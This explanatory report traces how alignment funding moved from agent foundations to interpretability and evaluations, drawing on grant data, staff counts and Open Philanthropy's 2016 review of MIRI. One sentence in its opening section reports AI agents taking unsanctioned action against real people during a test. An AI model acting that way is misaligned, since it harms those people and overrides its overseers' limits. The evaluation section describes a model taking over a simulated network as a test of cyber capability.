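# How alignment funding moved from agent foundations to interpretability and evaluations

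## The three kinds of research and who pays for them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the goal as AI that does what people want without harmful side effects and stays under human control. This is hard because engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. In training, a computer adjusts a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers, until its outputs look right, but the finished network may still act in ways its makers did not choose. For example, AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that in July 2026, during a routine test, AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

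Until about 2020, much of the then-small alignment field studied the mathematics of idealised agents, chiefly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Since then, most new money and staff have gone to interpretability, which studies the insides of trained networks, and to evaluations, which test what models can and will do. Large sums have also returned to theory since 2025. The three kinds of research produce different things and need different resources, which partly explains the shift.

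### Agent foundations

Agent foundations research uses mathematics and philosophy to study the nature of idealised systems that reason and act, without assuming how they are built. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of an annual survey of the field, lists agency, decision theory and concepts among the building blocks these researchers try to formalise.

One of their questions is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check, a problem called logical uncertainty. In 2016 MIRI picked five of its recent results for review by the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and four of them dealt with this question.

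Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi should presumably give a chance of about 10% that it is a 7. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that ordinary probability theory does not allow this. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). If the digit is a 7, then that statement is a mathematical truth, and any other truth implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. So a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 has to be just as certain about the digit. The theory allows doubt about a coin that nobody has looked at, but not about the many calculations that any real machine has not done.

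Garrabrant and colleagues' partial solution treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence becomes a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at the prices it sets. The traders are all the strategies a computer can run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

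Suppose the reasoner priced "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for digit after digit. About one share in ten pays out $1, so a trader who kept selling would make an average of 20 cents a share and unlimited profits over time, which the criterion forbids. Prices for far-off digits must therefore settle near 10 cents if there is no fast way to predict the digits.

The paper contains an algorithm that meets the criterion and proofs of what follows from the criterion, for example that the reasoner's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. The algorithm is not a usable program, because it wastes computing resources and most of the guarantees hold only in the very long run. Garrabrant and colleagues called the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

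Agent foundations research produces definitions and theorems, and its cost is mostly salaries. MIRI ran on about $2 million a year in 2016. Its executive director, Nate Soares, told Open Philanthropy that $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. His list did not include computing power, and a proof requires no access to any company's model. The work needs people who can do it and people who can judge it, and Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people who could judge it.

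### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers explain a trained network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, correctly completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model first identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or had memorised the answer from a similar sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to find which internal features produced the answer.

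A single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, so they could not read the answer directly from the network's neurons. Instead they trained a substitute network with 30 million units, called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another on the way to the answer, cut it down to the important parts and grouped related features by hand. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features for saying "Austin". The network also used a more direct shortcut alongside these two steps.

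That graph describes the substitute, so the team checked it against the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the intermediate step is real, at least for this sentence. But this example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw a small fraction of what the model was doing.

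This kind of research produces an explanation of part of a network, backed by experiments. It takes a lot of labour. Twenty-seven people signed the Anthropic paper, compared with five for *Logical Induction*, and annotating one graph in full can take a researcher one to two hours. Some of this labour is becoming cheap. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do the grouping for 3 to 6 cents on a small graph and about 60 cents on a large one. The model found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions of the Dallas type, but on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers already knew was there.

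Training the substitute network also costs money for computing power. Access is the harder constraint, because the method works only for people who have the network's internal numbers. For the leading commercial models, only the company's own staff have them. Anthropic's researchers could examine the inside of an Anthropic product, while Patel and colleagues at Stanford worked on Gemma-2-2B, a small model that Google had released for anyone to download.

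### Evaluations

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or what it will do when it has the chance. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack.

AISI built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", to test whether a model that starts with a foothold in a company's network can take over the rest without help. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).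 The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results apply to small and weakly protected systems. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

A test result depends partly on how much computing the model can use. Each attempt on "The Last Ones" could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran models on seven sets of tasks with far more computing than usual. Scores rose substantially on several sets, and newer models usually reached higher scores with the extra computing. A test that allows little computing may therefore understate what a model can do, and the error may grow as models improve.

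Evaluators also need specialists to build the tasks, and human experts to attempt them to establish that a task takes a person "20 hours". AISI has timed people on just over a third of its shorter cyber tasks. Evaluators need the developer's cooperation too. AISI tested versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic supplied, and it runs such tests with some safety filters disabled.

Evaluations also keep costing money after a test is built, because a test becomes useless once every new model passes it, whereas a theorem stays proved. AISI has already concluded that tests on undefended networks will soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. Models are improving fast enough that evaluators have to keep building new tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that this OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

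### How a subproblem becomes a budget

"Solving alignment" is too broad a task for a grant or a job, so funders and employers use smaller categories. They take these from a decomposition, which is a way of dividing the alignment problem into subproblems.

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah wrote about the field for Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals (RFP), a funder's public call for applications in research areas it names. Olah (2021) divided safety failures into known and unknown ones. Developers can anticipate known failures or see them in a model's behaviour, so testing catches them. For unknown failures, which nobody thought to test for, Olah proposed reverse-engineering trained networks into algorithms that a person can read, much as programmers review code. Anyone who accepts this division therefore has a reason to pay for interpretability. Olah also split the work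 into problems small enough for a single project, such as explaining neurons that respond to several unrelated things, so that researchers could apply to work on a specific problem.

The list had grown by 2025, when Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 research areas under five broad headings, with about $40 million to spend over five months. Seven of the areas came under "model transparency", including monitoring a network's internal activity and benchmarks for interpretability. Others covered tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. The list included some theory, such as the study of what kinds of solution training tends to favour, but no area was named for agent foundations or logical uncertainty. Researchers could still propose work on either subject, but they would have had to make a case for it under a loose heading such as "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence".

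Grantmakers' staff draw up these lists. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a training placement with the funder's grantmakers. The trainee may draft a section of a future RFP, usually after a long literature review and conversations with outside experts. Companies form teams around the same subproblems and then create job titles for them. Anthropic has a team called Interpretability, and Lindsay counted three openings there in interpretability in the personal newsletter *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*.

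Dividing the research differently would open it to different people. AISI's *Our priority research areas* starts from the challenges of stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that do not try. It then breaks these two challenges into questions for particular academic disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so a mathematician finds the mathematical questions early in the list.

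### Who pays

Philanthropic funders make grants for specific projects or as general support for a whole organisation. The largest in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it said it expected to commit over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field. It has encouraged its grantees to ask for more computing power and for higher salaries to compete for staff.

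They compete mainly with AI companies, which pay their own employees to do safety research. Every leading developer now has a team working out what its own AI is doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This spending does not appear in lists of grants. It may still be small by the companies' own standards. The opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) likened it to a rounding error beside what they spend on making their systems more powerful. But the companies own the models, which gives their staff an advantage in interpretability and evaluations that grants cannot fully provide.

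Governments both employ researchers and fund them. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading models. It also runs *The Alignment Project*, a grant fund for outside researchers that is backed by several types of payer. They include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and at least one venture firm. The fund's first grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and it can add computing credits.

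Venture investors buy a share of a company and hope to sell it for more, so they need companies with something to sell. Goodfire, which develops interpretability methods for understanding and editing AI models, raised $150 million from such investors in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, as it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

### Four explanations of the shift

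One possible reason the money moved is that funders compared what agent foundations had produced with the output of interpretability and evaluations, and paid for the research with better results.

Or they may have changed their view of which subproblems matter. A theory of logical uncertainty could be excellent mathematics and still have little to do with the risks from large neural networks. In 2016, Open Philanthropy separately judged that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. Better theorems would have answered only the first criticism.

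Hiring by AI companies could have changed the field even if no funder had changed its mind. They have the models, the computing power and the salaries, and they want people who can work on the systems they sell. Young researchers notice where the jobs are and train for them. Researchers and funders also follow fashion, taking up a subject because people they respect have taken it up.

These explanations can all be partly true, but each should produce a different pattern. If funders were responding to evidence, grants should follow results and shrink after disappointments. If funders came to see the problem differently, the wording of their RFPs should change, perhaps before any new method has proved itself. If hiring drove the shift, it should have changed where people work more than what foundations give. If funders were following fashion, they should keep funding a subject after their original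 reasons for it have weakened.

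## What the counts of grants, papers and people show

No public record splits alignment funding reliably by research area, so nobody can say exactly how much money moved. Several people have made partial counts by sorting grants, papers or staff into categories. The counts of papers and staff leave little doubt that agent foundations is now much smaller than interpretability. The counts of grants are weaker evidence. In one, all the interpretability grants since 2005 total less than a single grant that Open Philanthropy made in 2023.

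### Share and amount

A field's share of funding is the money it receives divided by all the money given. The share can fall because the field lost money, or because everything else grew. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Suppose that one field received $10 million of this every year:

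| Year | All commitments | The field's grants | The field's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $10 million | 6.0% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $10 million | 2.8% |
| 2026 | $1,000 million | $10 million | 1.0% |

This field's share of funding has fallen by five-sixths, although nobody has cut its budget. It would need about $60 million in 2026 to keep the share it had in 2024.

A fall in the amount of funding for agent foundations means that funders have withdrawn money, while a fall only in its share means that they have spent new money elsewhere. They may have preferred other work, or the field may have had few people left to hire. The second reason is plausible because few people can do agent foundations work.

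A history of AI safety compiled in 2026 lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including papers, grants and the founding of organisations. Research on foundations and strategy, a group that includes agent foundations, fell from 67% of the events up to 2013 to 6% of those since 2024, but the number of such events barely changed. There were six among the nine events of the first period and about five among the 82 events, excluding grants, of the last. Because the first period covers nine years and the last only two and a half, the number per year rose. However, the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly, which may account for that rise.

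### Open Philanthropy's grants from 2022 to 2024

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (October 2024) is the best-known count of grants. Barnes downloaded Open Philanthropy's public list, kept the grants for risks from advanced AI, excluded those for policy and sorted the rest by research area, usually from the grant's name alone. Barnes found about $28 million in technical grants for 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of it, or about $19 million, mostly through one request for proposals for language model benchmarks. All other technical work received $62.1 million in 2022, $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a fall of 83% in two years.

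In this count, both the amount and the share fell, but the count was incomplete. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed with most of the analysis but replied that the 2024 figure was not comparable with the earlier ones, because the year had two months left and the website did not yet list every approved grant. Barnes's projection could allow for the missing months but not for the unlisted grants.

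Open Philanthropy has since put its 2024 technical safety spending at about $50 million. If that figure covers the same kinds of grant, Barnes was missing about $22 million. If all the missing money went to work other than evaluations, that work received $31 million, half its 2022 level. If the missing grants were split the same way as the listed ones, work other than evaluations received $16 million, a fall of 74%. In either case, its funding fell a lot, though probably by less than 83%.

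Barnes's figures show little about agent foundations, because the areas that shrank also include interpretability, robustness (making models hold up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and forecasting. The figures also leave out much of the money for training researchers, which Open Philanthropy paid from a separate programme.

Some of the fall may have been unrelated to the merits of any research area. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical grants for a year or two. The team had also looked for projects it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to fund. An RFP for one kind of project lets a small staff handle many similar applications together, which may have helped evaluations get funding when staff time was short that year.

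### A total for interpretability that is far too low

The history compiled in 2026 covers more funders. It lists the recipient and amount of 79 grants, which total $763.6 million. Evaluations received $96.7 million of this, nearly all in 2024 and 2025, and interpretability received $1.04 million.

The history's interpretability total, which covers all funders and all years, is too low. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the research group Eleuther AI $2,642,273 over four years so that Nora Belrose could study interpretability and hire others to help. That grant alone is two and a half times the total. A 2024 Open Philanthropy grant of $1,095,017, for David Bau's research on language models at Northeastern University, is also larger than the total. Open Philanthropy gave another $737,000 to a group led by Atticus Geiger, partly for teaching materials and mentoring, and $116,072 for a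 researcher in Bau's laboratory, as recorded in *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023). These four grants come to $4.59 million, and they are only some of the interpretability grants from one funder.

The error affects one of the history's main conclusions, that interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as its funding would predict. The prediction multiplies a field's grants by the average number of papers per dollar. With $4.59 million in grants instead of $1.04 million, the multiple drops from 37 to about 8, and any other missing grants would lower it further. Interpretability may still produce many papers for its grant money, but nobody can tell from these data how many.

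The figure for evaluations has different problems. About $76 million of it is government money, and much of that consists of the full announced budgets of new safety institutes. Canada's C$50 million is for five years and Australia's A$29.9 million is for four, so the institutes had not spent most of it by 2025, and they may not spend all of it on evaluations. But the compiler classified Britain's £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI as field-building, although AISI is one of the largest evaluators in the world. Moving that item would more than double the total for evaluations. The total also includes only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, while Barnes found about $19 million in 2024 alone.

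Evaluations probably received more grant money than interpretability in 2024 and 2025, but the apparent ratio of 93 to 1 depends mostly on which grants the compiler found and how they were labelled.

### Larger and newer records

Manifund, a platform for funding projects, maintains two more complete records. Its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, revised up from about $400 million in an earlier edition, and an expected $1 billion in 2026. It also lists an expected $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some have changed a lot. For example, the earlier edition listed $350 million for Longview.

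Taken at face value, the bulletin's figures show funding from Coefficient Giving more than doubling between 2025 and 2026, while its share of the listed total falls from about 72% to 54% because other funders grow faster. Some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another. The bulletin doesn't divide its totals by research area, so it can show how much the whole field has grown but not which areas received the money.

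Manifund also found that Coefficient Giving's public database is a poor guide to its recent grants. In mid-October the database listed $287 million for 2026 across the two funds that Manifund adds together, but Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August alone. The database did not include a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, or $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. An estimate of theoretical research funding based on the database would therefore miss some of the largest recent grants. Totals for past years also change. The 2025 total for one of the two funds fell from $97 million in September to $85 million a month later, apparently because staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

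Manifund's other record, Trace, is a database that held more than 4,500 grants in August 2026, going back to 2003 and worth $2.8 billion, according to *Announcing Trace*. It is a much better starting point than 79 grants, and users can break it down by cause. But Manifund warns that AI did most of the labelling and may have made mistakes, and that some totals are guesses because the funders do not report their donations. Trace itemises only 9% of an estimated $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Someone would still have to check the labels by hand to get a reliable figure for interpretability.

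### Papers

Paper counts avoid the problem of unpublished grants, though they measure attention rather than money. The 2026 history counted preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for a journal, by searching their titles and abstracts. Its search for interpretability papers used specialist terms such as "mechanistic interpretability", the reverse-engineering approach that Olah proposed. An earlier version of the search also included the word "interpretability" alone and returned several times as many papers, because people throughout machine learning use the word. A separate search counted AI safety papers of all kinds, each once.

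| Year | Interpretability papers | All AI safety papers | Interpretability as a percentage of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

Interpretability papers increased almost tenfold in four years, and safety papers as a whole increased almost elevenfold, so by this measure interpretability did not become a larger part of the field. The last column is only a rough comparison, because the two searches used different terms and some interpretability papers may be missing from the wider count.

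The same method fails for agent foundations, which hardly appears in the searches before 2024. The research is much older, but the name is fairly new, so the searches miss papers that don't use it.

Another count from 2026 used a language model instead of keywords to classify papers by their titles and abstracts. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model classed 2,328 as AI safety papers and sorted them by subject. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers (the match with the 2025 preprint figure is a coincidence). Dangerous-capability evaluations had 55 and agent foundations had 27, or about 1% of the safety papers. In 2023, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, as the largest subject.

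The count of conference papers understates the amount of work in both of the smaller subjects, because it excludes technical reports, blog posts and workshop papers, where much safety research appears. For example, it would exclude AISI's reports on Claude Mythos Preview. Evaluations can therefore receive a large share of the grants and produce few conference papers even when the funded work is going well.

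The conference data also suggest that safety funders pay for little of this research. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one. The search for links missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, too few to change this pattern. Most of the growth came from researchers with no visible tie to the organisations in the grant lists, so a change in what researchers publish did not necessarily begin with a change in what foundations fund.

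### People

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts staff instead, in full-time equivalents (FTEs). Its table of technical safety organisations has 604 FTEs at groups still active in 2025, about twice McAleese's estimate for 2022. The rows for each research area add up to 122 FTEs in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and 8 in agent foundations. MIRI had another 10 in agent foundations, but the table treats its technical research as closed in 2024. That closure alone removed more than half of the listed FTEs in agent foundations, so the area shrank in absolute terms as well as in share.

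These numbers are rough estimates. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its published research, then made what McAleese called an intuitive guess. McAleese also gave each organisation only one label. All 40 people listed at Anthropic therefore count as interpretability researchers, and they make up a third of that category, although the company does other safety research too. Google DeepMind's 30 all count as miscellaneous, although *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists an interpretability team and a team that runs evaluations among the company's safety teams.

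The totals are probably too low as well. One reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years rose with each revision as overlooked organisations came to light, and suggested that the true figure for 2025 might be 50–100% higher. McAleese thought the estimates had risen partly because the newer method applies each organisation's current staff count to every year since its founding. This gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. McAleese agreed that the method made the estimate for 2015 too high.

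Because of that assumption, the table can't be used to date the shift. It can show roughly where people worked in 2025, and the gap between agent foundations and interpretability is too large for these errors to explain. If agent foundations had twice as many researchers as McAleese found, and only half of Anthropic's 40 worked on interpretability, interpretability would still have more than six times as many people.

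### Salaries, general support and pledges

In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, McAleese estimated company spending on safety research, which grant lists leave out. McAleese multiplied the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover benefits, offices, computing and other costs. The estimate for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, was about $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. McAleese thought this was low even at the time because companies spend so much on computing, and the companies have grown a great deal since then.

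The same method shows that a count of grants misses much of the money spent on interpretability. McAleese put the full cost of an Anthropic employee at about $600,000 a year. If only half of the 40 people in the staff table worked on interpretability, they would cost $12 million a year. The four Open Philanthropy grants above total $4.59 million, and the largest lasts four years. A count of grants misses little of the money for agent foundations, because companies have less reason to fund it.

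General support causes a different problem, because the funder need not say which research it is for. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces commitments that several funders, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, made to one research group during 2025 for both research and field-building. Anyone sorting grants by topic must give such money one label, guess how to divide it, or leave it out. One large grant can also dominate a year's total. Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was general support for OpenAI.

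Funders also tend to record a multi-year grant in full in the year they approve it. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley. A yearly chart would show this grant as $11 million in 2021 and nothing afterwards, although the centre had an average of $2.2 million to spend each year. Coefficient Giving's billion dollars for 2026 includes similar commitments, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Some grants also reach researchers through another fund. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, as McAleese notes, so adding the two funders' totals counts that money twice.

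Pledges are the least reliable figures. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, announced about $160 million when it opened in February 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November. The 2026 history identifies $18.7 million in AI safety grants that the fund had made by then, while McAleese estimates about $32 million. Some recipients had to give money back. The bulletin's $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is also a forecast. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber threats as well as model safety. On 1 November Manifund still could not find a published list of these grants.

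## Open Philanthropy's review of agent foundations and its grants to MIRI, 2016 to 2020

Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 and published its sceptical assessment at length. Over the next four years, it still raised its support for MIRI from $500,000 a year to more than $4 million a year.

### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy staff had talked with MIRI for years and still found its research hard to judge. MIRI worked outside academia, on questions that often belonged to no established subfield. For the review, MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months, all on "highly reliable agent design". The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the aim of this work as an agent that reliably pursues its objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls this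 work one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

The selection leaned towards work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request, because the funder wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's four technical advisors. The others were Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four advisors read each written paper, and Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers.

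MIRI had not yet written up logical induction, the theory that treats probabilities as prices, and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. Instead, MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make AI safer. At the end, Dewey, two colleagues and the advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

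### Difficulty and relevance

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much progress MIRI had made and whether its research would reduce the risks from AI. To help measure progress, Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. The answers in its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) vary widely.

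A paper by Fallenstein and Kumar did best in the review. It concerns a program that may replace itself with a new version only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version may later do the same, so the program has to prove something about a system that also relies on proofs. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult. A sufficiently strong consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot straightforwardly prove that a successor using the same logic is safe.

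Fallenstein and Kumar's method lets a program be replaced a limited number of times. A program that can pass n rounds of checking approves a successor that can pass n − 1, and more rounds require stronger mathematical assumptions. They built the method into an existing proof-checking system. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. Nobody had yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself.

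Reviewers thought much less of "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", a paper about predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive late. One wrote that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and found gaps in MIRI's proof.

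"Inductive Coherence" gives a way to assign probabilities that respect the logical relations between statements. One reviewer objected that the paper's algorithm takes doubly exponential time. If it took 2^(2^n) steps, for example, the number of steps at n = 10 would have 309 digits.

Open Philanthropy concluded that the five results were "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as a notable exception. It compared the total to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would produce substantially more in that time. This judgement did not cover the rest of MIRI's work.

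The advisors had stronger doubts about the work's relevance. They generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing risk, although some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

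The advisors explained why in their written reviews. One considered Fallenstein and Kumar's paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". This advisor expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. Another rated the same paper about as promising as other safety proposals, but thought developers would probably build systems "trained to reason well but whose reliability is ultimately an empirical question", which is the kind of system evaluators now test.

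The advisor who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" objected that its guarantees cover only what a reasoner will eventually believe. A real system has limited time to compute before it acts, and it can be safe without perfect beliefs if it accurately estimates its own uncertainty. The advisor preferred research such as the work on Q-learning, a popular method for training AI by reward. Researchers had noticed that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good a situation is, and their correction improved the performance of working systems.

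### MIRI's reply

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with many of the criticisms. He wrote that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was particularly compelling alone. They interested MIRI because one paper had a method for respecting logic, the other had a method for learning patterns, and the simplest versions of the two did not work together. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction. The advisor who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" had also noticed this conflict and thought it might lead to something more exciting than the paper itself.

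Soares also defended the slow algorithm as progress, because a computer could run it in principle, while earlier theories of ideal reasoning described methods that no computer could run at all. He agreed that research like the Q-learning correction was worthwhile, but expected other machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

He traced most of the disagreement about priorities to two beliefs. He and the advisors agreed that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned, but he thought it would be much harder to align such systems without that understanding than the advisors did. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first than they did. Someone who holds both beliefs has a reason to fund theory even if neural networks are the most successful kind of AI. The mathematical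 quality of MIRI's papers could not settle whether either belief was correct.

Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to predict the results. Soares estimated the chances that outside reviewers would find each paper bad, "meh" or good:

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What outside reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | An important milestone |
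| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | One did not find it particularly interesting; the other was not extremely impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found gaps in the proof; the other thought it added very little |

He was about right on the last two papers and too pessimistic about Fallenstein and Kumar's. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. One reviewer said the proof didn't establish the result, but thought the proof could be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

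MIRI also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. This prediction is harder to assess. In an email that Soares appended to the reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, reasoned that the most useful ideas would probably have a simple core that looked obvious to anyone who had not spent years on the problem. He thought that difficult proofs were often a sign that MIRI was still confused.

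### Why $500,000 and not $1.5 million a year

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because it had doubts about the research. It also worried that MIRI had little experience with machine learning, and that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk.

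Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, partly because it was unsure of its own verdict. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest of the advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, possibly because he understood it better. Even if MIRI was right, few other funders were likely to support it. Open Philanthropy also wanted more people working on AI risk, including some who looked for ways that standard approaches might fail, and it hoped for better results from MIRI's new research on machine learning.

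Other reasons for funding MIRI had little to do with the papers. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others did. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them.

Open Philanthropy thought someone could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 partly as a signal, since this was close to what it expected to give stronger academic researchers. A renewal the next year was likely, but after two years Open Philanthropy would probably want impressive results from the machine-learning work, a clearer case that the research was relevant, or some other new benefit.

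MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" when it announced the grant, but said logical induction had made it more confident than the reviewers were that the earlier papers were steps in the right direction.

### The grants that followed

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI sooner than it had planned, mainly because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer, whom it did not name, was an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. It was still sceptical overall because of its advisors' opinions, but it was now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI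 would look like a strong endorsement.

| Award | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff decision after the review |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | About half of MIRI's expected budget |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Committee vote |
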